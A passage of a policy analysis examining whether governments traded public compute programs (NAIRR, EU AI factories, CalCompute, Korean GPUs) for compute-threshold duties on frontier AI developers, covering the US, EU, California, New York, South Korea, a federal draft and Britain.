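RAND's role in the order became a political dispute. The Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published a letter in which Ted Cruz, its senior Republican, accused RAND of having "an outsized role" in the drafting. Cruz cited a Politico report that RAND staff had supplied substantial written drafts, mainly for section 4, while a RAND spokesperson had described the contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions. The letter is partisan, and in it Cruz also accuses RAND of helping the administration censor social media. His claim that the order contained all six of Alstott's recommendations is overstated. Alstott wanted independent assessments of frontier models and the option of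 holding back unsafe ones, whereas the order asked companies to report their own test results. The order also set its cluster threshold at about 32 times the peak speed of 10,000 A100s, much higher than Alstott's example of 10,000 advanced chips.

Even so, RAND's work likely influenced section 4, since the two used the same threshold, covered many of the same subjects and appeared a short time apart. RAND's influence on the cloud provisions is harder to separate from that of other proposals. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), published the same month as the order, also called for cloud companies to check customers who used very large amounts of compute. It suggested starting the checks at the amount used to train models such as GPT-4, which would have covered existing systems.

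The White House set the compute threshold to cover future models rather than existing ones. In May 2024, Heim and Koessler still placed the frontier at 10^25 to 10^26 operations, below the American threshold. Companies had to report plans for training runs above the threshold, but this requirement put little burden on the industry when the order was signed, so the White House had little to compensate it for.

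### What the people involved said

Deputy chief of staff Bruce Reed said Biden was "as impressed and alarmed as anyone" by AI, according to an Associated Press story carried by Fortune (2023). Biden's science advisers and his Cabinet each discussed AI at two meetings before the final review in the Oval Office, which was scheduled for 30 minutes but took 70. In another Fortune story (2023), Reed recalled that Biden had watched the latest *Mission: Impossible* film, whose villain is a rogue AI, and had found "plenty more to worry about".

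Former president Barack Obama also advised the chief of staff, the national security adviser and Reed on the order, according to TheBlaze, which relayed an NBC News report. Aides said Biden had asked Obama to help the team craft a policy that would both promote innovation and address the dangers. Biden seems to have wanted both goals from the start, rather than reaching them through negotiation.

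Buchanan explained the connection between the goals in CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024), a public interview at a Washington think tank. "You can go faster when you go safer," he argued, pointing to the railroads, where safety standards reduced accidents and allowed trains to run faster. If Buchanan described the administration's thinking accurately, its officials did not see safety rules as a burden they owed anyone compensation for. But he gave the interview more than a year after the signing, when he had reason to present the administration's policies as consistent.

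Journalists came closest to claiming that the order was the product of bargaining. The day after the signing, Political Wire (2023) quoted Politico's view that the order's vast scale suggested an effort to "paper over the growing tension between Washington's rival AI factions". This is a plausible account of why the order was so long, since an administration can keep several groups of supporters content by giving each its own section. But under that arrangement each group gets what it asked for without accepting anything it opposed, and Politico's remark does not describe the threshold and the NAIRR as two sides of a deal.

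No official, academic or legislator in these accounts describes the research resource as a concession made in exchange for the reporting duty, or the reverse. Nobody denies such a trade either, and the question seems not to have come up. Stanford HAI's *Unlocking Public Sector AI Innovation* (2023), a notice for its event with Eshoo, presents the pilot simply as the order's way of promoting innovation and competition.

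### Whether it was a bargain

The order did not make either program a legal condition of the other. Commerce could have collected reports and the NSF could have run its pilot independently.

It is also hard to name anyone who gave something up in exchange. The AI companies are the obvious candidates because they took on the duties, but Microsoft had already asked for more regulation than it got. Its 2023 policy plan, *Governing AI*, called for licensing of powerful models and, separately, for more computing resources for academic research, according to GeekWire's *How can humanity reap AI's rewards and minimize its risks?*. Microsoft thus supported both halves of the package before the order existed, so it does not appear to have accepted one in exchange for the other. Cruz did accuse established AI companies of benefiting from the order, but he meant that the regulation itself would protect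 them from competitors.

The academics, who were far below the threshold, gave up nothing either.

A better argument that the pairing was deliberate is that the White House worried about the power of large companies and included the NAIRR as a counterweight. Several critics of the technology industry attended the San Francisco meeting with Li. The Los Angeles Times' *In San Francisco, Biden says AI has ‘enormous promise’* (2023) reported that one of them, the children's advocate Jim Steyer, warned afterward against letting "a small handful of large companies" control the technology. Section 5 of the order also directed agencies to address concentrated control of key inputs to AI. Officials with these concerns could well have seen public compute as a useful addition to rules for frontier developers. The package would then have been designed deliberately, though it still would not have been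 a conditional bargain.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which ended the reporting threshold, but the NAIRR pilot continued. His AI plan that July recommended building on the pilot, as the House Science Committee notes. The pilot's survival proves little on its own, since the NAIRR had supporters in both parties before Biden took it up. But it fits with the separate histories of the two proposals, and there is no sign that anyone treated the end of the reporting duty as a broken promise.

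The public evidence therefore suggests that the White House packaged the two policies together without a deal that made one conditional on the other. It took the public compute plan from a task force and its academic supporters, and the compute threshold from people working on security and frontier AI. It put both into an order that covered almost everything the government wanted to do about AI.

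An executive order is poor evidence about private negotiations because, unlike a law passed by Congress, it comes without a public record of sponsors, failed amendments and changed votes. Biden didn't need votes for the order, so he had less reason to bargain for support, but he still needed agencies to carry it out and companies to comply without suing. He also needed Congress to fund any expansion of the NAIRR beyond a pilot, since a president cannot appropriate money. Any promises made to secure that cooperation could be missing from the order's text.

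Official explanations can be incomplete too. In the CSIS interview, host Gregory Allen pointed out that officials must state the reasons a law requires but need not state all the reasons they had. He was talking about the chip export controls, but the same is true of an order that relies on the Defense Production Act. Internal drafts and memos would be better evidence, but under federal law the public cannot request Biden's presidential records until January 2030, and confidential advice to the president can stay closed until 2037.

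## The EU AI Act, the AI factories and how they were made

The European package consists of two laws. The AI Act, which contains the compute threshold, needed the agreement of both the European Parliament and the Council, where ministers from the member states vote. An amendment to the rules of EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing partnership, created the AI factories. Both laws took months to pass, and journalists followed the AI Act closely, so there is better evidence about who wanted what than for the American order.

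### How the threshold works

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as a "model with systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law, defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The classification therefore legally depends on what a model can do, and training compute above 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that the model has high-impact capabilities.

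The same recital, which appears in Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, counts fine-tuning and synthetic training text as well as pre-training. Suppose a company spends 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP on pre-training, just below the threshold, and a tenth as much again on the other two. Its total is

9.5 × 10^24 × 1.1 ≈ 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP,

which is enough to trigger the presumption.

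The company then has two weeks to notify the Commission, counted from when it crosses the threshold or learns that it will. With the notification, it may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk because of its "specific characteristics" (European Commission, *Article 52*). *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) says these arguments must be based on the model's capabilities. Disappointing test results would therefore probably help a company more than evidence that it has few customers. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, it rejects them and the model keeps its classification.

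The Commission can also designate a model that a developer failed to report, or one trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. It may do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. For models below the threshold, Annex XIII of the act lists seven things to consider:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute, or a substitute such as cost, time or energy use
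- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- test results, including how autonomously the model works and which tools it can use
- its reach among businesses, which the Commission presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users in the EU
- the number of registered end users

Designation partly addresses the objection that better algorithms can give models below a fixed threshold dangerous abilities. It is slower than a presumption because officials must notice the model and make a case for designating it. A developer with new reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider once six months have passed since designation, and again six months after a refusal. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, without revealing trade secrets.

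Article 55 also requires developers of models in the category to test them, reduce their risks, report incidents and keep them secure. The tests must include documented attempts to make the model misbehave, and the developer must consider risks to the whole EU, including any that arise during development. Incident reports go to the AI Office, the Commission's unit for supervising these models. Developers can follow an approved code of practice to show that they comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*. Those who don't must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

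The act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A university that trained a very large model for research and did not release it would therefore appear to have none of these duties.

The Commission can change the 10^25 figure through a delegated act, a rule that it writes and that Parliament or the Council can block. Article 51 requires it to do so "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, but sets no schedule. The Commission could also add thresholds or supplement compute with benchmarks. It says it wants to keep singling out the most advanced models, which would mean raising the threshold as the largest training runs grow.

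### The law behind the AI factories

EuroHPC dates from 2018 and pools money from the EU, national governments and companies to buy supercomputers. Its 2021 rules gave it six objectives. The Council of the EU's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173 as regards an EuroHPC initiative* (2024) added a seventh, "to develop and operate the AI factories". The amendment defines an AI factory as a supercomputer, or part of one, set up for AI, together with a data center, dedicated access, technical services and staff who know how to use it.

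EuroHPC could now buy "AI-optimised" supercomputers, designed mainly to train large general-purpose models and run new AI applications. It could also upgrade the machines it already had. A site hosting one of those machines could apply to become an AI factory if it showed that the computer was powerful enough to train large models. Sites with new AI supercomputers had to set up a single point of contact to help start-ups, smaller firms and scientists.

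Start-ups and small and medium-sized companies get dedicated access to the AI factories. Universities, public bodies and larger companies may also use them, according to EuroHPC JU (2024), which runs the program. In its draft, the Commission had stressed start-ups and innovation, and the Council added research to several of the aims.

The EU pays up to half the purchase price and up to half the operating costs of each new AI supercomputer. The host country, or the group of countries behind the site, covers most or all of the rest. The EU can allocate a share of the machine's computing time equal to its share of the total cost, so never more than half. EuroHPC owns the machine and, after at least five years, may transfer it to the host, sell it or retire it.

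### Whether access depends on the AI Act

Under the amendment, only proposals for "trustworthy and ethical" AI in line with EU values are eligible for access. The instruction that created the NAIRR pilot set no such condition, so on this point the European package comes closer to being conditional.

Still, the condition is loose. The amendment does not define "trustworthy", require applicants to prove that they comply with the AI Act, or refer to Article 51 or 55. It leaves the detailed access conditions to EuroHPC's Governing Board, which could require more. A compliance test would also have little to check in most cases, since a start-up training a small model has none of the systemic-risk duties.

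The amendment sets no limit on the size of a training run either. A host site must show that its computer can train large general-purpose models, so the law encourages large runs. If a start-up trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP on a public machine and put it on the market, it would have the same duties as a company that had used its own chips.

The recitals link the two laws more explicitly than the articles do. They state that start-up access "complements" the AI Act's guardrails, and they call for the amendment to apply without undue delay so that its timing matches the act's. In practice, the coordination was loose. The amendment took effect on July 9, 2024 and the AI Act on August 1, but the act's duties for general-purpose models began only in August 2025, and either law would stay in force if the other failed.

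### From the speech to the vote

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT was released, and the proposal had no compute threshold. According to European Sources Online, the Council settled its position in December 2022 and Parliament in June 2023. The two then had to agree on one text. The timetable below shows the last year of the legislative process alongside the history of the public compute program.

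| Date | AI Act | Public compute |
|---|---|---|
| September 13, 2023 | | The Commission's president promises start-ups access to EU supercomputers |
| By November 16, 2023 | | The Commission and EuroHPC announce wider access to existing machines |
| November 18, 2023 | France, Germany and Italy oppose binding rules on foundation models | |
| December 8–9, 2023 | Parliament and Council negotiators reach a deal | |
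| January 24, 2024 | Belgium presents the final text to member states | The Commission proposes the AI factories |
| February 2, 2024 | All 27 member states' ambassadors approve the deal | |
| March 13, 2024 | Parliament approves the act | |
| April 24, 2024 | | Parliament gives its opinion |
| May 21–23, 2024 | The Council approves the act (May 21) | The Council agrees on the amendment (May 23) |
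| June 17, 2024 | | The Council adopts the amendment |

The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced the supercomputer plan in her annual State of the Union speech. The Next Web (2023) described her approach to AI as a set of guardrails, governance and innovation. The AI Act would supply most of the guardrails, a global panel of experts would advise on governance, and access to supercomputers would support innovation. She justified the plan by saying that Europe had three of the world's five most powerful supercomputers and that "we need to capitalise on this", according to Sifted's *EU will allow European AI startups to use supercomputers*. The European Commission's *State of the Union 2023* (2023), a list of the year's new initiatives, lists the intended users as "ethical and responsible AI start-ups".

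Some of Europe's largest companies had warned in an open letter that June that the AI Act would hold back innovation. The Commission therefore already had critics to placate in September, two months before the three governments' joint paper appeared. ITPro's *France, Germany, and Italy align themselves on AI regulation* notes that negotiators for Parliament and the member states agreed on stricter rules for the most powerful models before the joint paper came out.

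The joint paper broke that agreement. In *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*, the governments of Italy, France and Germany (2023) argued that the dangers lie in how people use AI rather than in the technology itself. They opposed any two-tier system of duties and "un-tested norms" for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. They proposed that developers write codes of conduct and publish a "model card" for each model, describing its size, abilities, limits and safety tests. Developers would face no penalties at first, but sanctions could follow if they repeatedly broke the codes.

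The three governments wanted lighter regulation, and their paper did not request computing power or money. According to Bertuzzi (2024), who covered the talks for the news site Euractiv, they were protecting start-ups such as France's Mistral AI and Germany's Aleph Alpha. Parliament refused to exempt the most powerful models and leave the burden on smaller firms. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI, France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules* reported that a tiered compromise seemed less and less likely.

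Yet the negotiators reached that compromise within three weeks, after more than 36 hours of talks. All developers of general-purpose models would have transparency duties, and those whose models posed systemic risk would have additional duties. The three governments were unenthusiastic about the deal. They tried to influence the text in the following weeks, Bertuzzi reports, but negotiators had already settled its operative parts. France looked for allies to change or reject the deal, while Belgium, which was chairing the Council, told member states to accept or reject it as it stood.

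### Compute as a way to win over reluctant governments

On January 24, 2024, while the member states' approval of the AI Act was still uncertain, the Commission launched an AI innovation package. It proposed the AI factories, set up the AI Office and promised funding for generative AI that it expected to produce around €4 billion of public and private investment by 2027. Belgium presented the final text of the Act to the member states the same day, and their ambassadors approved it unanimously nine days later.

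This timing is the best evidence that public compute helped persuade governments to accept the threshold. The choice of beneficiaries also supports this, since the AI factories would serve European AI start-ups, the kind of company that France and Germany wanted to protect. Five days before the launch, Newman and Gil (2024) reported in *EU AI startups may get EUR3 billion of public funding* that the strategy followed concerns that the EU led in regulation while its start-ups fell behind in investment. A French minister could have used the package to tell Mistral that the EU offered support as well as rules.

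But von der Leyen had promised compute before the dispute, two months ahead of the joint paper. By November 16, the Commission and EuroHPC had announced wider access to their machines (ERA Portal Austria, 2023). In that announcement, the European Commission's *Commission opens access to EU supercomputers to speed up artificial intelligence development*, officials also promised to change the EuroHPC rules to make the access lasting. France, Germany and Italy still published their objections two days later, so if these plans were meant to win their support, the promise alone had not worked.

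Accounts of how each government came to support the act point to other causes. In Germany, the digital minister, Volker Wissing, had resisted the act but found himself isolated within his own coalition. He said he had won improvements for smaller businesses, according to Silicon UK's *Germany ‘To Approve’ EU’s AI Act*. In IAPP's *EU countries vote unanimously to approve AI Act*, his spokesman named one specific request, a clarification about medical devices. In Bertuzzi's account, Italy had no leading AI start-up to defend and wanted to avoid a quarrel while it chaired the G7.

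France is the most important case because it held out longest. Open Future's *Compromise text approved by the Member States* (2024) says France thought the 10^25 threshold was too low. Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement* reports that France dropped its opposition after obtaining a promise of regular updates to the threshold and a recital protecting business secrets. Foo, writing for Reuters, also mentions a lighter administrative burden for high-risk AI systems, a separate category in the act. Bertuzzi presents the threshold review as something France still wanted from the act's implementation. This fits the final text better, because Article 51 sets no interval for reviews. But all three reports describe France's conditions as changes to the regulation or to how the Commission would apply it, and none mentions supercomputers.

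The AI factories would also have been an odd concession to France in return for the threshold. Parliament, which had insisted most strongly on binding rules, had no compute to offer. The Council itself adopted the amendment, and Parliament could give only an opinion. It adopted that opinion by 525 votes to 32, with 21 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *EuroHPC initiative for start-ups to boost European leadership in trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2024), but a vote against would not have blocked the program. The Commission could propose the amendment, but national governments pay at least half the cost of the machines they host, so France would have had to help pay for what it was being offered.

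### A new purpose for an existing program

Alternatively, the Commission may have found a new use for computers it already had. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2024) supports this explanation. The amendment would need no additional money from the EU budget, only a "redeployment" of EuroHPC's resources, and the Commission had carried out no consultation or impact assessment for it. In 2023, Thierry Breton, the internal market commissioner, described Europe's strength in supercomputing as "built through decades of vision, experience and investment", according to Silicon Republic.

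Three of the EuroHPC supercomputers, LEONARDO, LUMI and MareNostrum5, ranked among the world's best in November 2023, and two larger ones were planned. LEONARDO is in Italy, and the planned machines were for Germany and France. The Italian, German and French governments, which objected to binding rules, each had a EuroHPC supercomputer or expected one before anyone proposed the AI factories.

EuroHPC also had practical reasons to change its rules. The pandemic and a shortage of microprocessors had delayed its machines by up to two years, and the old rules limited how far it could upgrade them. The Commission argued that upgrading would cost much less than buying new computers of equal performance. The price of AI chips had also jumped. Commission officials wrote in a paper issued with the January package that global private AI investment had risen from €8.9 billion in the last quarter of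 2022 to €16.5 billion in the first quarter of 2023. They described mastering generative AI as a key to Europe's competitiveness and technological independence.

The AI factories began with existing money, but they were more than a rebranding. Before the amendment, EuroHPC's rules did not allow it to offer the kind of large-scale AI training and services the Commission wanted. The amendment let it buy computers specifically for AI and reserve access for start-ups, and it made AI a permanent part of EuroHPC's work. A much smaller first step had come in November 2023 with the Large AI Grand Challenge, a competition in which up to four start-ups would share €1 million and get supercomputer time. The winners had to release their models under a non-commercial open-source license or publish their research findings.

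This explanation accounts for more of the evidence than the idea that the plan was a concession. It explains why von der Leyen announced the plan when she did, why the Commission could draft the law without an impact assessment, and why nobody negotiated over it with France. It does not explain why the Commission published the proposal on January 24. Officials may have hoped that good news for start-ups would ease the vote, but the promise to amend the rules was already two months old, and soon after the December deal was a natural time to keep it.

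### Whether it was a bargain

The AI Act's compute threshold and the EU's public compute program are not legally conditional on each other. The threshold would apply even if EuroHPC had no computers. Projects must be "trustworthy and ethical" to use a public computer, but access is not a reward for accepting the threshold.

The European record is unusually informative on the second test, whether identifiable parties made an exchange. There was bargaining over the threshold, and France dropped its opposition after getting assurances, but that trade was over the rules themselves. Mistral and Aleph Alpha lobbied their governments about the rules for models, and the reports do not describe either company asking for supercomputer time in return for accepting them.

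Those involved did not describe an exchange at the time either. An unnamed official at France's economy ministry told Agence Europe that the country's position had become favorable "because we have been heard". If the ministry had won privileged computing access for French start-ups, it had good reason to announce it then, since the win would have been popular and easy to explain. When the Commission's executive vice-president Margrethe Vestager launched the package, she said that start-ups needed computing power and that the Commission wanted to give them "privileged access" to it, but she did not present this as compensation for regulation.

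European officials openly and repeatedly connected the AI Act with the AI factories. The European Commission's press release for the January package, *Commission launches AI innovation package to support Artificial Intelligence startups and SMEs* (2024), introduced the measures as following the political agreement on the act. The Commission's *AI Act* page now lists the act and the factories as parts of a "wider package" for trustworthy AI. The White House put the two American policies into one order without relating them, whereas the Commission stated how the European ones fitted together. It said that Europe should both regulate AI and help its own companies build it, and that each policy was worthwhile by itself.

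The fourth test, whether either half would survive without the other, cannot be judged yet because both are still in place. In January 2026 the Council extended the EuroHPC rules to cover gigafactories (Council of the EU, *Boosting AI with supercomputers*). That summer the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems but left the 10^25 threshold unchanged. The compute program has expanded while the EU has delayed part of the AI Act. That would be strange if governments had accepted the act in exchange for the program, though the delayed duties are not the ones that depend on compute.

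The evidence therefore suggests that the EU deliberately paired its compute threshold with public compute, without making one conditional on the other. The case against a bargain is stronger here than in the United States, because reporters and officials described in some detail what France, the most reluctant government, demanded, and compute was not included. An informal promise remains possible, since negotiators met in private and several of the sources were anonymous. But France would have to have chosen not to mention it, and it would have to have added something to the supercomputing plan the Commission had already announced.

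## Other jurisdictions with both halves or only one

California, New York and South Korea have adopted both compute thresholds and public compute programs, and members of the US House have drafted a federal bill that contains both. Britain, Canada and India have funded public compute without a binding threshold. If governments offer public compute to make thresholds acceptable, the two policies should usually appear together, and problems with one should cause problems for the other. A government that places no duties on frontier developers should also have less reason to fund compute.

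### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on September 29, 2025. Its threshold is 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, and the law covers developers once they start a training run meant to exceed that threshold.

The $500 million revenue test covers the previous calendar year and includes a company's affiliates. A company above the revenue threshold must follow the risk plan it publishes and summarize its risk assessments each time it releases a new frontier model. A smaller company above the compute threshold has to publish only basic facts about each model, such as its intended uses and the languages it supports. Both must report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can sue a company above the revenue threshold for up to $1 million per violation.

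The same statute creates a consortium to design CalCompute. Its 14 unpaid members would come from universities, labor organizations, public interest groups and the technical community. They would plan a publicly owned cloud platform, preferably inside the University of California, estimate its cost, suggest funding sources, and recommend how to choose its users. The compute threshold does not appear in this part of the act. A CalCompute user who trained a model with more than 10^26 operations would have the same duties as anyone else who did so, and a company would not earn computing time by complying with them.

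Only the CalCompute section of SB 53 depends on later funding, so the developers' duties apply even if CalCompute is never funded. SB 53 therefore fails the test of legal conditionality more clearly than the federal order did.

### How the duties joined the compute bill

The April 2025 version of SB 53 would have set up the CalCompute consortium and protected whistleblowers at AI companies, but it did not yet require developers to publish safety plans or report incidents. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis, listed no opponents. To show why California needed CalCompute, the staff quoted a newspaper report that Meta aimed to acquire 350,000 GPUs while Stanford's language-processing group had 68.

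The Senate passed the bill 37–0. On June 17 a group of experts whom Newsom had appointed published their final report on frontier AI. Three weeks later the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, announced amendments that drew on the report, according to Encode AI (2025), an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill. The amendments added the duties for frontier developers. The Senate had already approved CalCompute before the bill contained anything that CalCompute might have been meant to make more acceptable.

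The order of events may still have helped Wiener. A bill that has passed one chamber without opposition is a convenient place to add a more controversial proposal, though the Senate had to vote again on the amended text. But this legislative tactic doesn't require anyone to accept the duties in return for the cluster.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists thirteen changes that narrowed the bill to meet opponents' objections. Legislators dropped independent audits that would have begun in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also removed the attorney general's power to redefine who is covered and let companies keep risk assessments of models used internally private. None of the changes concerned CalCompute. The business groups that opposed the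 bill or wanted it amended, including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, got lighter rules. France similarly asked for changes to the AI Act rather than for supercomputers.

In California the same coalition wanted both a compute threshold and public compute, so it had no reason to trade one for the other. In Washington, the threshold and the NAIRR had come from different groups. Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025) describes the law as the end of a multi-year campaign for AI safety and as a way to "democratize access to the computing power used for artificial intelligence". Fei-Fei Li, who had lobbied Biden for the NAIRR, co-led the expert group whose report Wiener used for the law's duties on developers. In 2024 the California Legislature had passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which combined duties for developers with nearly the same CalCompute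 consortium, but Newsom vetoed it.

Senator Scott Wiener presented CalCompute as an additional benefit. In *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a press release from September 2025, his office called it "an industrial policy for AI" that would give start-ups and researchers infrastructure. His office quoted eight supporters, including Bruce Reed, who had worked on the 2023 order in the White House before joining the advocacy group Common Sense Media. Most of them cared about safety, and none mentioned CalCompute, although one said that the bill "democratizes AI".

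### California leaves its compute half unfunded

The developers' duties took effect in January 2026, but CalCompute did not. State officials left it out of the budget during a May review, according to StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources to help communities keep pace* (2026). Without funding, the state could not appoint the consortium, according to the UC CalCompute Coalition's *What the Consortium Does*.

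An independent group that had been working with the Government Operations Agency then formed a consortium with the agency's approval. Its director, Daniel Romo, told StateScoop that the group already had the necessary connections. It includes researchers from seven California universities and from New York's Empire AI, and it plans to deliver the report required by the statute by January 1, 2027. The organizers' nonprofit, which has taken the program's name, CalCompute, tells donors that it is not a government agency and asks them for $3,700 for language models to help with research and writing, and $10,000 to rent computing power.

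California is a fairer case than the revocation of the federal order for the fourth test, whether the two halves depend on each other. Trump's return changed much of American AI policy at once, whereas California had the same governor and legislature when one half stalled and the other went ahead. Anyone who had accepted the duties for the sake of CalCompute had good reason to complain in May, but nobody seems to have asked for the duties to be relaxed. It would have been very unwise for a legislator or company to give up something valuable for CalCompute, since the funding clause made clear that the money might never come.

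The state has since moved to tighten the duties. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), published on November 18, announced recommendations for mandatory safety standards, continuous outside verification, emergency power to order a model shut down, and authority to cap the use of AI that designs its own successors. The announcement doesn't mention CalCompute, but according to StateScoop, the underlying agency report recommends building it as a publicly owned resource on which independent researchers could test advanced AI systems. The money would come from a surcharge on the fees that developers pay to independent verification organizations, the private auditors for which California recently passed a framework law.

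That surcharge would tie the two halves together more closely than anything in the American order or the European laws, because CalCompute would lose its income if developers stopped paying for audits. The audits, however, could continue without CalCompute. Developers would pay for the audits and also for the computers researchers would use to check the developers' work, so the surcharge is better described as a tax than a bargain.

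California's community college system has asked the state for $21 million next year to develop a more independent AI network, and the University of California is considering something similar, according to KQED's *Why California’s Universities Are Setting Up Their Own AI Data Centers* (2026). Their reasons are cost, data security and avoiding dependence on one vendor, which would apply equally in a state with no frontier AI law.

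### New York and South Korea

New York adopted its public compute program and its compute threshold separately. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed Empire AI in January 2024, and the state budget funded it that spring. CalMatters (2025) describes it as a $400 million initiative run through a consortium of universities. Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, about twenty months after Empire AI was funded. The universities already had Empire AI by then, so nobody could have offered it as a new inducement to accept the act.

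The RAISE Act largely shares California's definitions but is stricter in some ways. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), a comparison of state and federal proposals, developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours and face penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations, and large developers must keep the state informed of who owns them. In 2026, Illinois legislators passed a similar bill, SB 315, that also requires independent audits. The Future of Privacy Forum describes no public compute program in the Illinois bill, which makes it the closest American example of a legislature approving only the duties on developers.

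South Korea, like California, put both subjects in one statute. The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on January 22, 2026. Article 32 applies to AI systems trained with more compute than a threshold the government sets by decree. Companies must assess and reduce risks throughout such a system's life, and must be ready to detect and respond to safety incidents. The decree sets the threshold at 10^26 FLOP and limits these duties to systems that also use the most advanced technology and could seriously affect people's safety or basic rights. Article 25 directs the government to promote AI data centers and to help smaller firms and research institutions use them.

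A supplementary budget in the spring of 2025, rather than the act, provided about 1.46 trillion won (roughly $1 billion) for some 13,000 GPUs. Three Korean cloud companies, Naver Cloud, Kakao and NHN Cloud, won the contracts to buy and run them.

South Korea is unusual because its support also extends to the country's own model developers, whereas the compute in the American package went to researchers. In August 2025 the science ministry chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, SK Telecom, LG AI Research, Upstage and NC AI, to build national language models, and offered them public support, including GPUs for some. If any Korean company reaches 10^26 FLOP, it will probably be one of these. The same party could then both accept the duties and receive the compute, as under the nuclear treaty.

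An exchange of public compute for regulatory duties was possible in South Korea, but it explains poorly what happened. When the ministry chose the five teams, none had trained a model anywhere near the threshold, so the duties placed almost no burden on them and needed no compensation. The duties also apply whether or not a company uses state GPUs. The National Assembly had merged 19 bills into the act, many of them intended mainly to promote the industry, and the act's full title refers both to developing AI and to establishing trust in it. Like the EU, South Korea wanted to promote AI and regulate it, and stated both aims together.

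### A federal draft built on a different trade

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It would both impose duties on frontier developers and give the NAIRR a permanent legal basis, which supporters had earlier sought through the CREATE AI Act.

The draft defines frontier models by compute, with a threshold of 10^26 operations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Congress would thus restore by statute the figure that Trump removed in January 2025. Unlike the state laws, the draft would exempt any developer with revenue of $50 million or less, however much compute it used. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish a safety framework, as in California, and also hire a licensed auditor within a year of enactment and every six months after that.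 The auditor would check whether the framework was adequate and whether the company followed it. Violations could bring fines of up to $1 million a day.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, would license the auditors. The draft would authorize $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, according to Representative Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*.

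The draft puts the frontier duties in its first title and the NAIRR in section 423, between prize competitions and a study of liquid cooling for data centers. The NAIRR's users would include government bodies and small companies as well as researchers. The summary gives a budget for CAISI but none for the NAIRR. The draft connects the frontier duties and the NAIRR only through a testbed program, in which national laboratories, standards officials, the NAIRR and companies would work together on evaluating AI systems. Researchers could use the NAIRR without any connection to that program, and developers' duties would not depend on whether the NAIRR exists.

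The draft does resemble a political trade, but of different things. For three years, Section 121 would preempt state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, meaning states could not enforce them. States could still regulate how people use AI and could apply their general laws. In exchange, supporters of stronger oversight would get federal duties and licensed auditors.

Preemption had recently proved hard to pass by itself. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year pause on state AI laws from a budget bill. That pause would have covered AI systems in general. The new draft would preempt only state laws on model development, for a much shorter time, and would replace them with a federal regime.

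The three Republicans and three Democrats who joined in Representative Jay Obernolte's release, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), did not mention the NAIRR or computing power for researchers. Each side emphasized other goals. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, warned against "a patchwork of fifty different state laws", and Trahan praised the draft for establishing "real accountability for the most powerful frontier systems". The Future of Privacy Forum calls preemption one of the draft's most consequential provisions and does not discuss the NAIRR section.

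By the standards of the second test, the draft is much closer to a conditional bargain than any of the packages that pair thresholds with compute. Companies facing several state laws would get a single national rule, and California and New York would lose the power to enforce their own. People who want frontier developers audited would get audits backed by penalties. The sponsors describe the draft as a national framework that both parties can support, and have not called it an exchange.

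The terms also favor oversight more than they first appear to. The first audits could come as late as the end of the first year, and the summary gives no end date for them. Preemption would end after three years. Unless Congress extended it, a company might therefore receive three years of relief from state laws and still have the federal duties after the states regained their powers.

Under the draft, California could not enforce SB 53's rules on model development, but it could still build CalCompute, which doesn't regulate anyone. Congress would in effect separate two measures that California's legislators had put in one statute, and nothing in either measure would prevent this.

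The Great American AI Act remains a proposal. Obernolte and Trahan released it to collect comments before introducing a bill, and the Future of Privacy Forum considered its prospects uncertain. Congress had not passed such a law by mid-November, when Newsom was still condemning the federal government's "reckless failure" to create meaningful oversight of AI.

### Public compute without a threshold

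Britain has spent heavily on public compute but has put off any law for frontier developers. In October 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said his government would not rush to regulate AI. Days later, at its AI summit at Bletchley Park, the government raised planned spending on its AI Research Resource to £300 million. The program paid for Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with more than 5,400 Nvidia chips, and Dawn, a smaller machine in Cambridge.

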